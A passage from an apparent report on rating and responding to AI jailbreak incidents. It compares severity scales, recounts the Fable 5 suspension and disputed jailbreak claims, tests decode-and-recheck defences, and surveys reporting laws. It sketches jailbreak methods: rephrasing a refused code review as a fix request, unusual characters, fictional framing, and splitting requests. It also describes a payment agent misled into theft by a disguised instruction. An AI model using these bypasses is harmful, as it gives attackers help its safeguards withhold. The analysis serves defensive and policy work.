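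JEF can't meaningfully score the theft. None of its tests covers payments, and most chatbots will rightly translate Morse code.

| | Hospital instructions (invented) | Bankrbot theft |
|---|---|---|
| CJS inputs | Very large capability gain; narrow, difficult and secret technique | No capability gain |
| CJS result | Above what the sum of the axes implies | CJS-0, if it applies |
| JEF inputs | Two vendors, four models, no second subject, 90% fidelity | No suitable test |
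| JEF result | 3.9 out of 10 | None |
| AIVSS inputs | Base score 2.1, features 2.0 | Base score 8.7, features 6.0 |
| AIVSS result | 3.6 (Low) | 9.5 (Critical) |

The CJS scale and AIVSS rank the two cases differently because the CJS scale measures what an attacker learns, while AIVSS measures what a system does. If an assessor has to pick one, the CJS scale is the better choice when a model has helped somebody with hacking, and AIVSS is better when an agent has done something it shouldn't have. JEF is useful for finding out how many other products share a weakness. None of the results measures the loss. Bankr has since added a stronger block, and the AIVSS score drops to 6.4 if the assessor accepts it as a strong mitigation, even though no more money has been recovered.

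### Victims without a score

The employee in an earlier example altered a colleague's photograph and posted it in the team's group chat. The picture doesn't make anyone better at hacking, so its CJS capability gain is zero. None of JEF's seven tests covers the abuse of a person. AIVSS starts from damage to computer systems, and the image generator was not damaged. All three scales can therefore give a zero or no score to a harm rated as serious earlier in this report.

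The scales also don't account for harm to someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice about self-harm, or to the target of a racist campaign. AIVSS partly accounts for the case of a patient whose cancer an AI system fails to report, because it treats a false reading as damage to the system's integrity. But the base score doesn't depend on the outcome for the patient, so it is the same whether they get a second opinion the next morning or die.

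AIVSS doesn't account for the number of people harmed either. In OWASP's examples, an agent that shuts off a city's water supply scores 9.2, and a deepfake aimed at extorting one chief executive scores 9.3. Both are rated Critical, and the 0.1 difference isn't meaningful, but a scale for harm to people would put them far apart.

The scales were designed to rate techniques and vulnerabilities, so it would be a mistake to copy their scores into the "severity" field of an incident report. An assessor can avoid this by writing down who was harmed, and how badly, before calculating any score.

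### The lessons of CVSS

Software security has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for about two decades, and that experience mostly shows that severity scores are a poor way to set priorities. A CVSS base score describes how bad a flaw could be in general. It doesn't depend on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could reach the affected machine, or what that machine does. Resilient Cyber cites research from the ACM, a computing society, which found that ranking flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random.

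The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since stopped basing its deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS. Its replacement, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), is a decision tree in which questions about the flaw and the organisation lead to an action. Another method, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can cover as much risk as a strategy based on CVSS with an eighth of the work. But it ignores, among other things, how important the affected system is to its owner.

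The AI scales repeat some of these weaknesses. The CJS axes for ease and discoverability predict how soon attackers might use a jailbreak, but no axis records whether they have. Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak has different consequences in a customer service chatbot than in a model that controls a company's servers. The four axes give both the same score. Organisations are supposed to add this context themselves, but most of those using CVSS never did.

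AIVSS includes the context, but evidence of exploitation hardly affects the score. If researchers had demonstrated the flaw in Bankrbot but no one had used it to steal, the threat multiplier would have been 0.97 instead of 1.00, and the score would still have rounded to 9.5. OWASP chose such similar values because attackers can copy a prompt injection without programming skill, and because AI can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. That is a reasonable forecast, but it means the score can't be used to tell whether a flaw has been used for theft or only demonstrated. OWASP is working on an SSVC method for AI agents, which is meant to be used alongside AIVSS.

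An exploit forecast for jailbreaks would probably help more than any refinement of the axes. It would need records of which techniques attackers use and how often each succeeds, and current records are too sparse.

### Who does the rating

Resilient Cyber warns that a severity framework controlled by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. The dispute over the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension shows why. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce what the jailbreak had produced. On the CJS scale, which Anthropic published weeks later, that result would count as little or no capability gain. Anthropic may well be right, but it supplied the model, the comparison and the scale, and outsiders can't easily check its assessment.

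CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a US think tank, proposes that the government do the rating. Two agencies would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry. The last of these steps matters most, because it would give an independent answer to the question of what other models can already do. The agencies would judge severity on four axes:

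- universality: whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or many in several fields
- depth: whether it works for a single reply, a longer conversation, or an agent's extended work
- unlocks: how dangerous the content is, and whether people could get it elsewhere
- diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak

Depth has no direct equivalent on the CJS scale. It matters particularly for encoded prompts because a cipher that barely affects a short answer may spoil a long task. Unlocks isn't limited to hacking, so these axes could also apply to instructions for a biological weapon. However, CNAS gives no weights or levels, and a government can have its own reasons for calling a jailbreak severe.

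Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to manage the scale and considers OWASP the natural choice. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of OWASP's AIVSS project, which is a reason to discount the recommendation a little. The project's other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and US government agencies, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

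Even independent assessors may reach different scores. No study appears to have measured agreement between raters on any of these scales, and OWASP's examples suggest that agreement could be poor. OWASP gives the misled assistant 1.0 for self-modification because the agent updates its own goals. Under OWASP's published criteria, a 1.0 requires an agent that can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that can change only its own prompts or settings gets 0.5. An assessor who followed the criteria strictly would lower the sum from 6.5 to 6.0 and the final score from 7.1 to 6.7, changing the finding from High to Medium.

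Such disagreements most affect flaws with low base scores, because the ten features supply most of their total. The CJS scale is probably weakest on capability gain, where two experts could give the same output a 3 and a 0 if they compare it with different tools. JEF should be the most consistent, since much of it is counting models and running automatic tests, but its score still depends on which models and subjects the tester includes.

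Measuring agreement between assessors would take little work. A dozen assessors could independently score the same 20 anonymised incidents, and the scale's designers could rewrite the criteria whose scores varied most.

### Why have a common scale at all

Without a published scale, people argue about severity in words that have no agreed meaning. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic spoke of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the US administration stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. Both statements could be true, since one is about the technique and the other is about the source. With a scale whose axes they had agreed on, the two sides would at least have had to state how much help the output gave and to whom, and which of those judgements they disagreed about.

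Developers will also face too many jailbreaks to treat each one as an emergency. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing in April 2026. In June, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. If developers can't eliminate jailbreaks, they need a way to sort them by severity, and their customers need some assurance that "high" means the same thing at different companies. Resilient Cyber thinks the worst outcome would be a separate scale for every developer and regulator, because software security worked roughly that way before CVSS.

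Much of the benefit of a published scale comes from sharing the inputs to the score, so the formula doesn't have to be perfect. If a developer publishes only "CJS-2", a hospital can't tell whether the jailbreak matters to it. If the developer also publishes the four axis scores, the reasons for them, the tools it used for comparison and the date, the hospital can add what it knows about its own systems and reach a different rating. The hospital also needs to know who did the scoring, especially if the developer scored its own model.

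## Choosing a response and reporting the harm

The response to an incident depends on its severity rating, whether anyone can reverse the harm, and whether the harm is still under way. For example, a scam e-mail going out now can still be stopped, unlike one sent last year, even if both cost each victim the same amount.

### What each response can do

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
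| Block the technique | Attackers can reuse the disguise | Attackers switch to another disguise, and honest users meet more refusals |
| Limit what an agent can do | The weakness has no reliable fix | The agent becomes less useful |
| Suspend the service | Grave harm is under way or close, and nothing narrower would stop it | Everyone loses the service |
| Warn users | They can still protect themselves | A vague warning only worries people |
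| Remove content | It is still reaching people | Copies survive elsewhere |
| Help victims | Somebody has suffered harm | It takes time, and some victims are hard to find |
| Disclose publicly | Other products share the weakness, or the developer hasn't acted | Attackers read disclosures too |

Most incidents need several of these responses. For example, blocking misspelled names protects celebrities who might be targeted later, but it doesn't help a woman whose picture is already circulating.

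For agents, setting limits is usually a better use of effort than filtering. Resilient Cyber argues that filters are imperfect because they are probabilistic, and that agents need hard boundaries. The lists of permitted recipients in Bankr's documentation are an example of such boundaries.

A useful warning includes what the attacker obtained, when, and what the reader should do. People can act on "A stranger received the messages you typed on 4 May, including any passwords", but "Some conversations may be affected" is too vague to help them much.

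Helping a victim starts with asking what they want, since a public statement may draw more attention to an image than it has already had. Victims need a dated record for the police, a bank or an employer, so someone should save the evidence before removing the content. The exception is suspected sexual images of children, which nobody should copy. Adults can use StopNCII, a free service that makes a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on the victim's own device. Participating platforms use the fingerprint to look for matching images, so the victim never has to send them the picture.

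A public disclosure can name the product, the possible harm and the precautions without including a working prompt, as Adversa AI's account of the Grok data theft did.

### Reversibility and time

Withdrawing a system's permissions is usually the quickest way to stop ongoing harm, and it leaves the model and its logs intact for the investigation. If the harm is over, there is time to compare options.

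Irreversible harm justifies acting on weaker evidence. For example, a company that waits for proof before pausing a payment agent may lose money permanently, whereas it can restart the agent the next day if the pause was a mistake.

Rough numbers can help in choosing a response. Suppose a company learns that a disguised instruction might make its payment agent send money to strangers. It estimates a 10% chance each day that somebody will exploit this and take £100,000 (both figures are invented).

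| Choice | Cost of the response per day | Expected theft per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Suspend the agent | £2,000 | £0 | £2,000 |
| Allow payments only to approved recipients | £300 | £500 | £800 |

Suspending the agent is much better than doing nothing, but the limit on recipients is better still. If the company needs two days to set up that limit, it should suspend the agent in the meantime. The calculation works less well for injuries and humiliation, which have no agreed price, or when a single loss could ruin the company.

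Developers can decide some of this in advance. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The plan depends on confirming severity quickly, which did not happen in June 2026.

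### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small number of trusted organisations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, for defensive work. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic relied on Fable 5's safeguards to keep the public from using that ability.

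*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, later found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and then spoke to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

On 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. According to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials gave no details of the threat. That evening, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model without its approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users worldwide.

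The Amazon report is not known to have involved encoding, and the requests described here were in plain English. The best public description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic showed the report. According to an article in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that the researchers then turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs in several manual steps.

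Anthropic later ran its own tests on weaker models. Many of them, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws in the code. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model tested could do the same.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after being unavailable for nearly three weeks.

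### Whether the suspension was justified

The government had reasons to worry. Few people outside Anthropic could say how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, and a working attack on a bank can't be taken back. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the restricted model's full cyber abilities. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level.

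A separate British finding makes the worry more credible. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, whose team got malicious answers to single questions from Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps as an agent. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It is unclear whether this influenced the export controls. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covered only the Amazon report, so it doesn't show that the British jailbreak was harmless. However, Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

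The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the suspension. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* gives the administration's version. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Herrera and Nolan's source at Anthropic said the company had no warning that the government saw a national security threat.

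Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris said that defenders need a model to find, fix and test flaws, and called the restrictions "heavy handed". Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that it wasn't paying her. Dozens of specialists signed an open letter arguing that other models could reproduce the results. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some export restrictions may be warranted, objected that this one lacked clear rules and consistent standards. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, doubted that the government had the legal authority to impose it.

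A pause of a few hours would have been defensible on the evidence available on 12 June. The government could have used it to have an independent laboratory run the Amazon prompts on other models. Anthropic told officials that day that other models could do the same, but the order went ahead before the two sides had agreed on how to test the claim or what result would matter. A pause of nearly three weeks is much harder to justify on the Amazon report alone. By Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people, including defenders, used the model, while attackers could still get the same help from its weaker competitors.

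A narrower option would have been to send all of Fable 5's security work to a weaker model during the tests, without affecting other users. Anthropic's eventual fix works in much the same way. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

### The Pliny claim

In the same week as the Amazon report, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and that claim did involve disguised text. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* lists five alleged methods: using unusual characters, using fictional stories, adding a lot of surrounding text, imitating documents and splitting sensitive requests into smaller pieces. The outputs reportedly concerned hacking and chemistry.

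Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic denied the posted examples showed a real bypass, saying the technique had not got past its classifiers. Both sides could be partly right, because a model may answer an alarming-sounding question when the classifiers correctly treat the answer as harmless, and a screenshot of that answer will still look like a jailbreak.

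The public evidence doesn't settle how dangerous the outputs were. Even if they were dangerous, Pliny combined so many methods that nobody could attribute the outputs to the unusual characters without testing each method separately. An assessor should record this as a disputed claim about a technique, with no known victims, and shouldn't cite the suspension as proof that the claim was serious, since the reporting ties the export controls mainly to Amazon.

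### What stricter filters cost

After the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure applies to one technique in plain English, so it shows very little about ciphers.

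Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It gives no figure, so outsiders can't judge the trade-off. Fable 5 was already strict, because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests and made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. CyberScoop reports that security workers joked on launch day about basic defensive tasks it wouldn't do. Resilient Cyber's author was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when a classifier switched the conversation to Opus 4.8.

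A stricter filter can block many more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If a stricter filter stops 99 of those instead of 90, but blocks 3% of harmless requests instead of 2%, it stops nine more harmful requests a day and blocks about 10,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 1,100 for each.

That could be worthwhile if answering each of the nine requests would give real help with a biological weapon. It is not worthwhile if the requests are for bugs that any other model would find. The harm done by blocking also depends on what happens to the blocked user. A programmer who gets an answer from a slightly weaker model is barely affected, but a patient may die if a nurse gets no answer about an overdose.

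### Decoding a prompt and checking it again

The obvious defence against encoded prompts is to decode them before a classifier checks them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in the July 2026 study described earlier, with two small open-weight models, five classifiers and the same eleven disguises. The model transcribes and restates each request for the classifier. In an optional step, which the researchers call reguarding, the classifier also checks the text before it is restated.

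For each classifier below, the first column gives the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one disguise worked, and the second gives the share of 600 harmless test inputs that got no proper answer. All figures are for one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Defence | WildGuard: harmful requests that succeeded | WildGuard: harmless requests refused | LlamaGuard-3: harmful requests that succeeded | LlamaGuard-3: harmless requests refused |
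|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 25.8% | 89% | 25.8% |
| Classifier alone | 77% | 48.2% | 66% | 29.0% |
| With decoding | 68% | 62.3% | 78% | 33.2% |
| With decoding and a second check | 43% | 83.3% | 49% | 35.5% |

With WildGuard, decoding and checking twice cut successful attacks by 34 percentage points compared with the classifier alone, but raised refusals of harmless requests by 35 points. With LlamaGuard-3, the same method cut successful attacks by only 17 points but raised those refusals by less than 7.

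Decoding alone made LlamaGuard-3 worse, mainly because of requests disguised as program code. LlamaGuard-3 blocked 94% of these in their original form but only 21% after the model had restated them in prose, apparently because the restatement left out the details that had made them look dangerous. The second check included the original text again.

Decoding helped most with text hidden in images. Classifiers that read only text blocked none of these attacks until they had a transcript, and then blocked 67% to 90%. But an attacker who can choose among eleven disguises will switch to one that still works. Across the five classifiers and both models, 43% to 69% of harmful requests could still get through the full defence in at least one disguise, down from 89% and 94% with no defence. With the full defence, three of the classifiers also refused 83% to 91% of the harmless requests.

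In the main test, none of the 30 combinations cut successful attacks to 40% or less without refusing at least 70% of harmless requests. Adding a different kind of defence, which rewords a request several times and takes a vote, reduced successful attacks to 30%, but the combination refused 84% of harmless requests. The researchers tried this with only one classifier and one model. The decoding defence took 1.9 times as long as a classifier alone.

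These refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the harmless requests came from a collection chosen to look suspicious. Even with no defence, one model refused or hedged on about 60% of them. Larger models might also decode more accurately, and the study didn't test classifiers that check the answer. Still, a company would be unwise to refuse every request that a decoder finds suspicious. It could instead use the decoder to choose which conversations a person reviews. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time, and the user still gets an answer.

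### Reporting and removal duties in December 2026

Three laws create duties that could apply to harm from encoded prompts. None mentions encoding, so the duty depends on the harm and on who has to act.

| Law | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
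| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| US Take It Down Act | Public platforms for content posted by users | A valid request from the person depicted or their representative | 48 hours |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text of the EU law. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

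- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets the exact deadlines. Developers have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier to report early.

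A second EU duty, in Article 73, will cover "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gives its start date as August 2026, but lawmakers have since postponed it. According to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for most such systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Developers will then have to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect the investigation, and it is sensible to start doing so now.

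SB 53 has a much higher threshold. The kind of critical safety incident relevant to encoded prompts is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form, so it applies a legal version of the test for capability gain. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept them from the public.

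The Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person did not consent.

The EU also bans some image generators. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that since 2 December 2026, nobody may put a system on the EU market to make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general-purpose generator if it lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes. It may well cover a generator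 whose safeguards users can bypass by misspelling a name, because this kind of misuse has been public knowledge since 2024. The courts have not yet ruled on this, as the ban took effect only days ago.

### Who is left without a remedy

The table applies the reporting and removal duties to four cases, assuming that each happened in December 2026 and had the necessary links to the EU, California or the United States.

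| Case | EU incident report | SB 53 report | Take It Down removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bankrbot theft | Possibly, as serious harm to property | No, the loss is too small | No |
| The hospital hacking instructions, reported privately and never used | No, nobody has suffered harm | No, for the same reason | No |
| The explicit fake images of Taylor Swift | Possibly, if they breach fundamental-rights obligations | No | Yes |
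| The colleague's altered photograph in the team chat | Doubtful | No | No, it isn't explicit and the chat is private |

The colleague suffered serious harm, but probably none of these duties helps her. She has to rely on her employer and on whatever harassment, privacy or defamation law applies where she lives. The target of a racist cartoon and a DRB holder who sold during a price dip are in much the same position.

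A removal deadline can also be too long. The Swift post got 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours it was up, and a platform that took that long to remove it would still meet a 48-hour deadline.

Few of these rules provide compensation. The fines that the EU's AI Office can now impose go to the EU budget. California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the Take It Down Act's removal rule, but the Act gives victims no right to sue a platform. It makes publishing the images a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that consumer organisations can now bring collective actions under the AI Act, which may help when many people suffer the same harm. The AI Act puts no obligations on people who use AI systems privately at home, so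 their victims depend on national law.

People who don't know they are victims are the worst off, because they can't change a leaked password, complain to an authority or ask a platform to remove an image. Telling them is often the most valuable thing a company can do, even where no law requires it.

### A model report

The EU code's list of what to report is a good starting point for incidents of any size: the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the response, any recommendations, the cause, and any pattern of similar events. Under the code, developers can match the amount of detail to the severity and should record what they don't yet know. An assessor should add a severity rating, say what it applies to, and keep it separate from the chance of a repeat.

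Reporting under the code also includes the inputs that led to the incident. These belong in the restricted file with the output and the victim's name, so the main report needs only the type of disguise and a neutral description of the result.

This example, with invented details, is an employer's report on the colleague's photograph.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Second version, 9 March. Next review on 16 March. |
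| Facts | At 09:40 on 3 March, an employee used an image generator to alter a colleague's photograph without her consent, then posted the result in a team chat. It is realistic and mildly sexual. |
| Victim | One adult, whom all 12 other members of the chat know. The restricted file gives her name. |
| Disguise | Deliberate misspelling. The restricted file holds the exact wording. |
| Evidence | The chat record, the image and the generator's log. The times in all three agree. Two named investigators have access. |
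| Severity of the event | Serious. The victim says that she has missed three days of work and no longer wants to lead meetings. |
| Severity of the technique | Not rated. Nobody has tested it on other photographs or products. |
| Chance of a repeat | Low for this employee, who has lost access to the generator. Unknown for other users. |
| Uncertainty | Two members of the chat haven't confirmed that they deleted the image. Nobody knows whether anyone forwarded it. The generator might also have accepted the request without the misspelling. |
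| Action so far | A manager removed the post after 25 minutes. The employer has given the victim a dated record, offered her paid leave and asked what else she wants. An investigator has reported the weakness privately to the developer. |
| Legal duties | The Take It Down Act doesn't appear to apply. A lawyer is checking harassment and privacy law, and will report by 12 March. |
| Still to do | Contact the two remaining members of the chat. Ask the victim on 16 March whether the severity rating still seems right to her. |
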